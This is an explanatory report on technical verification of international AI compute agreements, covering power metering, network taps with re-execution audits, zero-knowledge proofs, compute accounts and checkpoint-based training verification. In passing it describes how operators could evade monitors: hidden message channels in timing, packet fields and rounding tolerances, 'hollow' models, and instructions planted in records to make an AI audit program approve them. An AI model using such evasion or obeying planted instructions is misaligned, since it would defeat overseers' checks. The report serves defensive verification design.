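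Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work power monitoring could miss on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. The worst case combines conditions that may never occur together, but a schedule they built to match the expected energy still hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. Adding other checks, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the worst case to 0.059.

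At a site with 100,000 chips, 41% of capacity is enough to complete the 10²⁵ FLOP run in about a week, and 5.9% is enough to complete it in about seven weeks. Both capacity figures assume that the declared work ran, which a meter cannot confirm. They also assume that all the electricity goes through the meter, so inspectors have to look for hidden cables and private generators.

### How independent are the layers?

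The case for six layers rests on how much a common-cause failure raises the chance of missing a violation. If three sensors each miss 10% of violations and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same violation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A 5% chance of a common-cause failure, such as a leaked key that lets the operator forge all three readings, raises this to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high.

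Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth sensor lowers the miss rate to 5.0%, whereas halving the chance of the shared failure lowers it to 2.6%. Two sensors with no shared causes of failure would miss only 1%. A verifier should therefore examine what its sensors share before buying more of them.

| What sensors may share | How one event defeats them | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
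| Physics | A staged load misleads every sensor that depends on electricity use | Combine power readings with network data or re-execution |
| Supplier | One maker's fault or hidden function is in every device | Buy from several makers; dismantle random samples |
| Cabling | One cut cable or power failure silences them all | Separate cables, batteries and local storage |
| Keys | One leaked key or broken algorithm allows forgery everywhere | Separate keys, different algorithms, different keepers |
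| Staff | One bribed technician services every device | Separate teams, with inspectors from different countries |

Physics is the easiest of these to overlook. The readings from a power meter, a heat camera and a microphone beside the cooling fans all depend on how much electricity the chip uses, because nearly all of that electricity becomes heat and the fans respond to the heat. An operator who stages the load therefore stages all three readings.

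Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", which seems fair for undeclared jobs at a known data centre but too generous for hidden data centres. Whistleblowing, interviews and spying on staff all fail if the forbidden project employs only twenty loyal people. The layers that use taps and analog sensors both rely on chips being tracked from the factory to find hidden sites. Chips that block forbidden work would help at those sites, but the verifier first has to find the factories and make sure that every new chip has the feature.

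People and devices protect each other to some extent. To tamper with a device, someone has to open the enclosure, swap the cable or write the false software, and that person might talk.

Extra sensors also produce extra false alarms. If each of three independent sensors gives a false alarm 1% of the time, at least one does so 3% of the time. Waiting until at least two sensors agree would cut false alarms to about 0.03%, but the verifier would then miss 2.8% of violations instead of 0.1%, even if the sensors fail independently.

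### Every sensor also reveals secrets

Daley objects that more monitoring can make an agreement less likely. To judge whether a training run stayed below a limit, a verifier may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing and which sites do military work. A government that fears revealing this will restrict the data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side will then demand more access, and the first government will become more afraid of spying. Better AI speeds up the cycle because it can extract more information from the same data.

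The fear is reasonable. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models.

Daley's partial answer is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Power sensors are well suited to this. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their classifier did almost as well when they kept only one in 256. In the simulations, the building meter needed two readings a second, or 172,800 a day, compared with 864 billion a day for a probe at full speed. An on-site computer that both sides have examined could reduce the data further, to one "alarm" or "no alarm" every five minutes.

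That would still send out 288 answers a day, and their pattern might reveal when a developer starts its experiments or how often its equipment breaks down. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers filtering unproven against a state. Filtering also can't stop intelligence agencies from combining the answers with satellite images and job advertisements.

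Filtering also makes disputes harder to settle. If the verifier receives only the word "alarm", the accused state can say the sensor was faulty, and neither side can show otherwise. The two sides could keep the full trace on site in a safe that needs both their keys, and open it only after an alarm. The inspected party would then worry about what future AI might find in years of old recordings. Deleting them after 90 days would limit that risk, but nobody could later re-examine the recordings from a suspicious week with better methods.

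## Recording network traffic and re-running samples of it

A power meter can suggest that chips are training a model, but it can't show which model they are running or whether the declared jobs ran. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper describes a way to check the jobs themselves. Devices on a data centre's cables hash everything that goes in or out. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and computers inside the building rerun the jobs behind them. The design suits rules such as running only approved models or never using a model for fraud, and it works with chips that data centres already own. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the chips, ideally less than a hundredth, and to be ready within weeks or months.

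### One request, from arrival to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request and the answer together contain about 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

1. The request enters a group of a few hundred chips through a network tap, and the answer leaves through the same tap.
2. The tap divides all the traffic into blocks and sends out a hash of each. It can't tell where one customer's request ends and another's begins.
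3. The operator and the verifier both store the hashes and note when each one arrived. The tap adds no times of its own, since their last digits could carry a hidden message.
4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list that matches hashes to jobs and gives the settings of each job.
5. Weeks later, the verifier challenges a hash at random. The operator has to feed the traffic behind it into an isolated audit room in the same building.
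6. Several computers in the room recompute the hash. If it matches, they run the declared model on the customer's request, compare the result with the recorded answer, and check that the job broke no rule.
7. If all the computers agree, their verdict goes to both sides. It normally consists of the hash they checked and nothing else.

The contract never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. An operator fails the challenge if it can't supply the traffic or if the traffic it supplies has a different hash. The operator therefore gains much less by destroying records than in earlier examples, because the verifier already holds hashes that show the traffic existed.

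The operator has to store a lot of data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that each token of an answer is sent with about 200 bytes of overhead. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, a site with 10,000 chips sends out about 350 terabytes a day. A month of that would fill roughly 350 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, before any compression. The drives would cost little compared with the chips, which are worth $300 million.

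### Why a convincing false record fails

An operator who used the chips for forbidden training might invent customer-service jobs to account for the time. If the operator writes the conversations after learning which hashes the verifier has chosen, the conversations won't match those hashes, however believable they are.

The operator could instead send invented conversations through the tap during the forbidden training, so that their hashes are on file, but those conversations would fail when rerun in the audit room. With the same request, weights and settings, the approved model should give one particular answer, and an answer from any other source would almost certainly differ within a few words. The dependable way to obtain the right answer is to run the approved model, and a chip doing that can't also be training.

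Generative AI makes it easy for an operator to invent customers. One model could write questions that nobody asked, and the approved model could answer them. The record would show the computation accurately but misrepresent its purpose. For example, the answers might be training data for a forbidden model elsewhere. Re-execution would only confirm that the approved model produced the answers, so the verifier would have to recognise their purpose from the content or from outside records, such as customers' payments.

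### Equipment that only one side trusts

The tap belongs to the verifier but may be able to read the operator's customer data. As with warhead measurements, the operator can't prove that the tap's processor has no hidden functions, so the design lets the operator check everything the tap sends out.

The tap's output goes through a fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one continues through both. A splitter contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. One branch carries the hashes towards the verifier, and the other gives the operator an identical copy. The operator has the same traffic as the tap, so it can recompute every hash and notice if the tap sends anything else.

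A rigged tap might still hide a message in the brightness or timing of its light. To prevent this, the operator adds a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal, then sends the same hashes on as new light with its own timing. The verifier has no reason to trust the relay, so another splitter sends a copy of its output back to the verifier's equipment, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

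The verifier's challenges enter the audit room over a one-way link. The link has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end, so the room can't use it to send anything back.

The operator could also hide messages in the ordinary network traffic. Each packet includes numbers that the sender can choose freely, much like the random number in the signatures that Simmons studied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* adds a filter that overwrites these numbers, an idea it traces back to Simmons. So that neither side can control the replacements, each side's device picks a number and commits to it by handing over its hash before either reveals its number. The filter then combines the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

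Cankaya wants at least three separate sets of computers in the audit room, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Because AI chips are too complicated to trust, each party would use a small, simple computer to supervise an ordinary AI chip. The small computer holds the recorded answer and gives the chip only the request, so a rigged chip can't repeat the answer the operator wants. But the operator writes the requests and might hide the answer in one for a rigged chip to find. Buying the chips from different suppliers would make this harder. The three sets also need different software, because otherwise one malicious file could take control of all of them and make them agree on a false verdict.

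Nobody appears to have built the complete system. The tap's designers have simulated theirs in Python at about 39 million bits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as many. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Many of the parts already exist. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into a filter for hidden messages. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, though unlike a treaty verifier, it does not have to assume that a hostile government owns the building.

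### Checking 10,000 requests a day

Suppose one workload in 100,000 is false. By the sampling formula from earlier, a verifier who makes 10,000 random checks a day has about a 10% chance of finding at least one false workload on any single day, about 50% after a week, and 95% after 30 days, or 300,000 checks. The hashes remain on file, so a verifier who becomes suspicious of a particular week can check more of it later.

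Re-running the samples takes little computing power. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations for a request of 6,000 tokens. At the chip speed assumed throughout, one chip can process 10,000 such requests in a little over eight hours. Chips generate text well below that speed, and an exact rerun may have to process many requests at once, as the original run did. Even if this made the work 100 times slower, 35 chips could keep up. If three parties each repeated everything, they would need about 105 chips, or around 0.1% of a site with 100,000 chips.

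Detecting one false workload in 100,000 is much more than a cap on training requires. If workloads are equal in size, one in 100,000 at a 100,000-chip site is the work of a single chip, which would need almost 800 years to complete the 10²⁵ FLOP run.

Rules about how people use a model are harder to enforce by sampling. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 1,700 of those requests helped design a weapon, they would be one in 10 million, and 300,000 checks would have a 3% chance of finding any.

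### When two correct runs disagree

Re-execution works best if a correct rerun gives exactly the same numbers as the original. AI chips often seem not to do this, because they round after each addition and the order of the additions can change. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and a small difference can eventually change a word.

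If the verifier has to tolerate such differences, the operator can exploit the tolerance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a method of checking approximate matches that still lets an operator hide about a tenth of a bit of information in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Approximate checks can still catch larger deviations, such as storing the model's weights less precisely to save computing.

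Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the differences are mostly predictable. The tests used two popular, unmodified programs for running language models on rented Nvidia chips. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit as long as they used the same type of chip, weights, software, division of the job among chips, and number of requests processed together. Results also matched across chips of the same type from two cloud companies. The contents of the other requests in a batch did not affect the results.

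The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to small whole numbers. One part of their software added up partial results in whatever order they arrived. Replacing that part made the results repeatable for one of the models.

Four of the five settings rarely change while a model is answering requests. For the fifth, the operator has to log one extra whole number each time the chips process a batch. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. The program matched all 71 million intermediate values in the hardest part of a model with 4 billion weights, at a length of 4,000 tokens. A verifier could therefore rerun a job without owning or trusting the same type of chip. Cankaya estimates that 10,000 checks a day with a much larger model would take about 90 server processors, possibly more.

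Rounding can also provide evidence of a false declaration. An operator might process more requests together than it declares and use the time saved for hidden work, but the undeclared batch size would often change the last digits of the results. However, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the chips were reading requests of more than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released software designed to give the same result for every batch size, which makes reruns simpler but removes this evidence.

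Exact reruns also restrict the operator. A software update can change the results, so the audit room has to keep every version of the software for as long as the verifier may challenge old records. The emulator has been tried only on Nvidia chips and on a simpler kind of model than most leading developers use, but Cankaya expects it to extend to other chips and models.

### Malfunction or cheating?

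Cankaya assumes that the operator is a *covert adversary*, a term from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for someone who will cheat only if the chance of being caught is low enough. The risk of detection deters such an operator when the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the gain from cheating. If a government would lose 20 times what it stood to gain, any detection chance above 5% should be enough. If the gain is as large as the loss, no detection rate is high enough. A state that expects a decisive military advantage, or plans to leave the treaty anyway, may therefore cheat.

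The covert-adversary model favours the verifier because catching a cheat once is enough. But a state can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise evading it in secret. It can also blame a failed check on a malfunction.

The second problem becomes serious when violations are rare. Suppose one correct record in 10,000 fails its check because of rounding, faulty memory or a bug, and one workload in 100,000 is false. In 300,000 checks, the verifier would get about 30 false alarms and three real violations. The number of false alarms normally varies by more than three, so the verifier couldn't tell from the total that anyone had cheated. If exact reruns reduced the false-alarm rate to one in 10 million, 300,000 checks would probably produce no false alarms, and three failures would stand out.

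Further tests could separate faults from cheating. A random memory error should affect only one record, while an undeclared software version should affect every record from the same machine. The audit room could also rerun a failed record with other plausible settings. If the rerun matched the record exactly with a batch size of 12 instead of the declared 11, a logging error would be a reasonable explanation, unless similar errors kept occurring and always freed up chip time.

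Cankaya calls for extensive testing before deployment to learn what ordinary failures look like, and for an agreed procedure for gradually disclosing more until the cause is clear. The working paper leaves that procedure to others. It cites the mistaken case against Iraq as a warning about acting on ambiguous evidence.

Judging what a job was for adds more uncertainty. Cankaya suggests AI programs in the audit room could read the records and look for forbidden uses. Such a program will sometimes flag innocent work. The inspected party also writes or selects much of the text the program reads, and could plant instructions to approve the record. Exact re-execution can show that the text is authentic, but it doesn't prevent the text from misleading the program.

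### What the tap cannot record

The tap misses undeclared sites, and it records only what crosses the boundary around a group of chips. An operator could train a forbidden model entirely inside that boundary and take the model out on a fingernail-sized memory card. The tap's designers acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent hidden work and is meant to stop the results from leaving.

An operator could also stage the traffic. Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 chips are answering customers, but 6,000 can handle all the requests. The other 4,000 can do hidden work while the tap records a complete and accurate set of answers. To notice this, the verifier has to compare the number of answers with what 10,000 busy chips should produce. The operator could also use a secret cable behind the tap to bring in answers from chips elsewhere, which the tap would record as if the data centre's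 own chips had produced them.

The design therefore depends on guards and inspectors as much as on cryptography. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, every device they touch, the tap's cables and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would also remove randomly chosen optical parts for examination. Sensors would check for radio signals and sound, since a server can send data through either, or through its power cable.

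Blocking every such signal is probably impossible, so Cankaya aims to keep hidden transmissions below about 1,000 bits a second, using filters, enclosures and jamming. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a hidden job could still send out a page of text as its result in less than a minute.

An operator can also send information, even more slowly, by pretending that a chip has failed and choosing the word at which an answer breaks off. The tap's designers estimate that a fleet of 200,000 chips with a normal failure rate could send about 1,000 bits a day this way.

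### Wiping the memory

A verifier can try to force any forbidden model out of the chips' memory by filling all of the memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then asking for the contents of randomly chosen positions. If the operator has kept 1% of the memory for something else, about 1% of the answers should be missing, so a few hundred requests should be enough to find one.

The operator could keep the random data somewhere else and fetch it when asked, so the answers have to arrive quickly. Reading a server's own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds and reading a very fast solid-state drive takes at least three. Disconnecting the server from other servers is a simpler way to prevent it from fetching data from them.

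Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes and filling its drives would take hours. An hour's interruption each week would reduce the site's capacity by 0.6%. The wipe also has to reach every drive, including spare space that ordinary software can't address, or the model could remain there.

Earlier systems used the same principle on smaller devices. One filled a phone's free memory so that any malicious program had to move to slower storage, and the resulting delay revealed it. Another kept a graphics chip fully occupied with a calculation while a secure program on the same computer timed it. Most of these methods need a timer very close to the memory. For AI hardware, the engineering company Amodo Design has carried out wiping experiments that Cankaya describes as early-stage. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a timer on the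 network could distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

### Checking training

The strongest results so far, the exact reruns and the emulator, cover only inference. Some common training software adds up numbers in an unpredictable order, but repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable.

Training also produces far more traffic between chips than inference does. A boundary around a few hundred chips is convenient for inference because the heavy traffic stays inside it. For a large training run, the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster internal links, perhaps by sampling them at random. The smaller boundaries help enforce a ban on training, because the taps would record the heavy traffic between groups of chips.

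To check one step of a permitted training run, the audit room needs the weights from before and after it. The operator can hash these during training and keep the files for later. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar system for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model. The system slowed fine-tuning by 11% to 36%, and for a model with 14 billion weights it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. The reruns ran on commercial secure hardware, which rival states might not trust.

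### Proofs instead of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the audit room. The operator would prove mathematically that the declared model produced a particular answer to a particular request, without revealing the model or the request. None of the verifier's devices would have to handle the operator's secrets. The tap would still be needed, because a proof about one job doesn't show that the chips did nothing else.

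The difficulty is that making the proof takes a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed a chip can make about 108 proofs a day, so 10,000 checks a day would occupy about 93 chips. A model 100 times larger would need about 930 chips, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in the system's own tests. Longer requests would require more chips.

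Xia and colleagues ran a public version of the same software and found it slower. They estimated that it would take about 25 minutes for a model with only 7 billion weights. In their measurements, proving one layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it, and proving a fine-tuning step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself.

Newer systems are much faster. In August 2026 the company Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take 13 chips about a day. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists the limits: requests could be no longer than about 16,000 tokens, and the system rounded the numbers in the model's main calculations to 8-bit integers. Attestable had not named its proof method or released anything that others could run, so a rival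 government could not yet have examined it.

The rounding matters because a proof about a simplified version of a model doesn't exactly describe the version the customer used. Either the operator has to serve the simplified version, or the verifier again has to accept small differences. Cankaya's emulator might allow a proof to include the chip's actual rounding, but this is an open problem, according to the working paper.

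An operator can also mislead a verifier with a valid proof. Xia and colleagues describe "hollow" models, which have the declared number of weights, but the weights are chosen so that a much smaller calculation gives the same answers. An operator could then claim credit for running a huge model while using few chips. The same trick could work against reruns, so the verifier should require the weights to match a model that evaluators have already examined. Faulty software is another risk. In one modified prover that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

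Cankaya has since called the working paper outdated, having underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs would become practical. In the same note, Cankaya says that less intrusive ways of capturing evidence than network taps look promising. If both expectations prove correct, the hash-and-challenge method would remain, but much of the equipment around it would change.

### An audit room at every site, or one shared data centre

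Until proofs are practical, states also have to decide where to rerun the jobs. An audit room at the data centre could be as small as three racks and would keep the operator's confidential data on site. But every data centre would need its own room, with programmable computers that belong to the verifier and can read unencrypted data. A leak from any of these rooms could expose a customer's message or a training method.

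*Verification for International AI Governance* describes the other option, a data centre that both sides verify jointly. Neither side has built one for this purpose. With the work in a single building, the two governments could spend more on inspecting and guarding it, and perhaps supervise its construction together. But operators would have to send their models and records to a place they don't control, and one break-in could expose all of that data. Cankaya prefers to keep the data inside each operator's facility but leaves open which arrangement governments would consider secure enough.

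## Compute accounts and training records written by the developer

A network tap sends the verifier hashes that the operator can't change afterwards. Much of what a verifier wants to know has no such independent record. Only the developer knows why it ran a job, what data went into a model and which safety tests failed, and it writes the records itself.

### An account of every chip-hour

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power among research, customers and other uses, and wants outside auditors to check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents this as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable AI. The group wrote its proposals mainly for American companies, but in *How to pace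 the US frontier* it describes them as promising for international agreements too.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a compute account as a database that a company would keep of every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For a research job, the entry would also list the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started the job. For a customer's request, it would give the model, the number of tokens and whether the result feeds into training. The company would also keep the text of the conversation, unless it has promised the customer not to. In one sample entry, an employee has used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to run a named training program on a named dataset.

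People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs. "Capabilities" work is anything that makes the company's AI more capable, even as a side effect. The company adds an estimate for idle chips, converts everything into H100-equivalents and publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company at full speed uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work and 19% to serve customers. After it slows down, those shares are 20% and 51%.

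The conversion can distort these shares even if every entry is true. Suppose a company uses 50,000 new chips for capabilities work and 50,000 H100s for customers. If each new chip does the work of four H100s, capabilities work takes 80% of the total. If the company counts each new chip as three H100s, it will report 75%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios partly for this reason.

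A developer can misreport the purpose of its computing more easily than the hours used. If its capabilities work is capped, it has a reason to label an experiment as safety research instead. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that still works when companies redescribe what they do. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss some that isn't harmless. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no separate allowance for safety research.

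To address the labelling problem, AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the computing they report as safety research. A company could still do capabilities research under that heading, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results free. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work. However, a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

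### What auditors would check

According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm both that the company used the chips they can see in the way it claimed and that it isn't using any others.

For the chips that auditors can see, AI Futures Project wants them to have about as much access as a privileged employee. Dean and Larsen also propose that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of that computing went to capabilities work, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. But the company writes the descriptions, and it can use a language model to produce a plausible safety rationale for almost any experiment. If readers recognise only one mislabelled project in ten, the chance of catching the company falls to 26%. Auditors who read the code and results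 should recognise more mislabelled projects than people who read only the descriptions.

Checking a database can't reveal chips that were never entered in it. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains how the IAEA handles the same problem with nuclear material. Each facility sends the agency an itemised list, which is useful mainly because the agency compares it with its own inspections and with outside information, such as news reports and data from other states.

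Krawec considers a similar list of data-centre hardware sound in principle but not very feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. Krawec rates a shared database of public information about AI, including company announcements, patents and chip shipments, much higher because researchers could start it without anyone's permission. Generated news stories could add false entries to it. The IAEA's database collects new items automatically twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each one by hand, which would become slow if most of the items were fake.

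### An error of about 6%

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method is too weak to verify a slowdown. A company has little to gain from falsifying figures it publishes only for transparency, but if those figures limit its research, it gains from every hour of computing it can hide or relabel. Executives might lie, or a group of employees might conceal work from them. Dean and Larsen worry most about work done on computing outside the account and capabilities work done under another label. Both can happen without an outright lie, so Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, in a document that carries legal liability. A chief executive who has to sign such a statement has a good reason to investigate the company first.

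Dean and Larsen argue that further auditing measures could keep the error within about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This figure is a forecast for a proposed system. It can hold only if auditors know about nearly all of a company's chips, and it can't account for forms of cheating that nobody has thought of yet. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

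Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on the promise being checked. If the error is 6% of all the company's computing, auditors could easily confirm a move from 66% capabilities work to 20%. The 15% cap used as an example in the blog version would be harder to check, because the true share could be 21%, which is 40% above the cap. The error is too large for checking a ban on particular training runs, because 6% of a site with 100,000 chips is 6,000 chips, which could finish the 10²⁵ FLOP run from earlier examples in about 48 days.

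### Committing to a training run

A verifier can test a training record more strictly than a compute account, because each stage of training is calculated from the one before. During a run, developers regularly save *checkpoints*, which are complete copies of the weights and some running averages that the training software needs to continue. The developer hands over a hash of each checkpoint, along with hashes of the data and settings used since the last one. Later, as in the audit room described earlier, a trusted computer repeats a randomly chosen stretch of training to check whether it produces the next checkpoint.

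The developer has to keep all the checkpoints. At 12 bytes for each weight and its running averages, one checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 12 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would fill about 400 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

Earlier methods judged such records by indirect signs. *Proof of learning* (2021) repeated stretches of training and accepted the record if the resulting weights were close enough to the recorded ones. *Proof of training data* (2023) relied on models' tendency to fit recent training examples unusually well. If the log lists certain documents just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do noticeably better on them. Better performance is evidence that the model was trained on them, but the developer may still have departed from the declared procedure.

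Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested both ideas against a cheat who knows the rules. At each step the cheat adds a small push towards wrong answers on chosen examples, as large as the check allows. They chose 100 examples that Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, had only narrowly got right. The push changed 86% of the answers, both with no check and with the proof-of-training-data check. Comparing weights stopped the attack when the verifier repeated one step at a time, but the attack succeeded every time when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The second result is more relevant because nobody would store a checkpoint for every step of a large run.

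Their own method, OVIG, compares gradients. A gradient lists, for each weight, how much a small change in that weight would change the model's error on a batch of data. Before the run, somebody trains honestly on several types of chip and measures how far the gradients differ through rounding alone. The limits are three times the largest differences. In an audit, the verifiers repeat a stretch of training and compute the gradient twice, once with the weights they arrived at and once with the weights in the record. If the two gradients differ by more than the limits, the record fails.

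In the stretches of training it examined, OVIG caught every shortcut that Su and colleagues tried: leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing an old update, calculating less precisely and altering the data. It also reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to zero, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. Honest training failed the check at most 0.43% of the time under the stricter limits, before they were tripled. With the tripled limits, the highest failure rate was 1.1%, when limits measured on one dataset were applied to another.

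For a run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 2,000, five verifiers who each repeated 5% of the training added 14.3% to the total computing. The results are encouraging, but the computing figures come from adjusting about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, whereas a leading developer trains all the weights of a much larger model from scratch. The tests also covered only attacks that change the gradients.

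### Whom OVIG has to trust

Su and colleagues designed OVIG for a customer who pays a cloud company to adapt an openly available model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the exact procedure beforehand. This leaves the cloud company little opportunity to fabricate a different training history, so it can wait until training ends to post its hashes. Under a treaty, the developer chooses the procedure and wants to keep it secret, so it would have to post the hashes during the run.

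The other assumptions also suit a commercial contract better than a treaty. Most of the verifiers have to be honest, which is hard to assume if they represent rival governments. The limits have to come from honest training, because inflated limits would weaken OVIG without anyone noticing, just as a corrupted reference recording stopped Kimpson's power detector from working. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns for inference. If they also become practical for large training runs, verifiers could do without limits.

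OVIG gives the verifiers whatever data they need and does nothing to keep it private, so a treaty version would have to run inside something like the sealed audit room. It also assumes that everyone involved wants to make money. In the example with 5% of the training audited, the cloud company pays a deposit of about $493, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A deposit would not deter a government seeking a military advantage.

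### A thousand checkpoints, on time or late

Suppose a developer has permission for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 10,000 chips need 29 days, and it saves 1,000 checkpoints, about one every 42 minutes. The developer could send the verifier each checkpoint's hash as soon as it saves the checkpoint, or it could write the same log afterwards and deliver all the hashes on day 40.

| Check | Hashes sent during the run | All hashes sent on day 40 |
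|---|---|---|
| An expert reads the log | Looks genuine | Looks genuine |
| Checkpoints match their hashes | Yes | Yes, since the developer hashed the finished log |
| The verifier repeats random stretches | True stretches pass, false ones fail | True stretches pass, false ones fail |
| Arrival times | One hash every 42 minutes for 29 days | 1,000 hashes at once |
| Agreement with power readings from the same month | The developer had to commit before seeing any objections | The developer could adjust the log to fit |

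If the log is true, the two versions differ only in when they arrive. The delay matters if the developer used the chips for something forbidden during those 29 days and needs a false log to hide it. Generative AI can produce the engineers' notes and a believable graph of the model's improvement, but the developer has to actually train a model to get 12 terabytes of weights that further training would turn into the next 12 terabytes on the list.

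By day 40, the developer has had 11 days to use the same 10,000 chips for the innocent training it claims to have done, enough to produce 38% of the checkpoints. If the verifier repeats ten random stretches of that training, the chance that the developer actually ran all ten is less than one in 10,000. But after a few months' delay, the developer could have completed the whole innocent run, and every stretch would pass. A developer who sends hashes every 42 minutes doesn't have that extra time, so it would need a second cluster to do the innocent training while the first did the forbidden work.

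Hashes sent on time don't rule out a run that took place earlier. The developer might have trained the model secretly last year and now be sending hashes of old checkpoints on a believable schedule. To prevent this, the verifier can supply a new random number each day, which the developer has to use to shuffle the next day's data. The starting weights should also be generated from such a number, because otherwise the first checkpoint could already contain months of undeclared training.

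Finding small falsifications takes a lot of computing. Suppose the hashes arrived on time but the developer used forbidden data in ten of the 1,000 stretches and listed harmless data instead. If the verifier repeats 30 stretches, it has a 74% chance of missing all ten. Repeating 300 stretches catches the developer about 97% of the time but uses 30% as much computing as the original run. Re-running a sample of customers' requests takes far less computing because each request is tiny. A verifier can catch a developer who replaced much of a training run, but it would probably have to accept that it will often miss one who tampered with 1% of it.

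### Other runs and other models

Even a flawless training log covers only one training run. If the site in the example has 20,000 chips, the log explains half of its chip-hours that month, and the other half could have gone to a second, undeclared run. Verifiers have to rely on the compute account for those hours, despite its weaknesses. Developers might also divide a large job into pieces that each stay below a legal threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, bases its conclusion on what a cloud provider could realistically observe. Under a treaty, however, the cloud provider may belong to the developer or answer to the same government.

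A dataset's hash also doesn't show where the data came from. A developer could commit to a collection of text on time, train on exactly that text and pass every check, even if a forbidden model at a hidden site had written it.

Matching the deployed model to the one that evaluators tested is easier in principle. Evaluators hash the weights they test, which exposes any later change. Repeating the tests on the deployed model is a poor substitute, because a changed model can score almost the same. When Su and colleagues manipulated the training of an image classifier, the model made all ten of the mistakes they wanted, but its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

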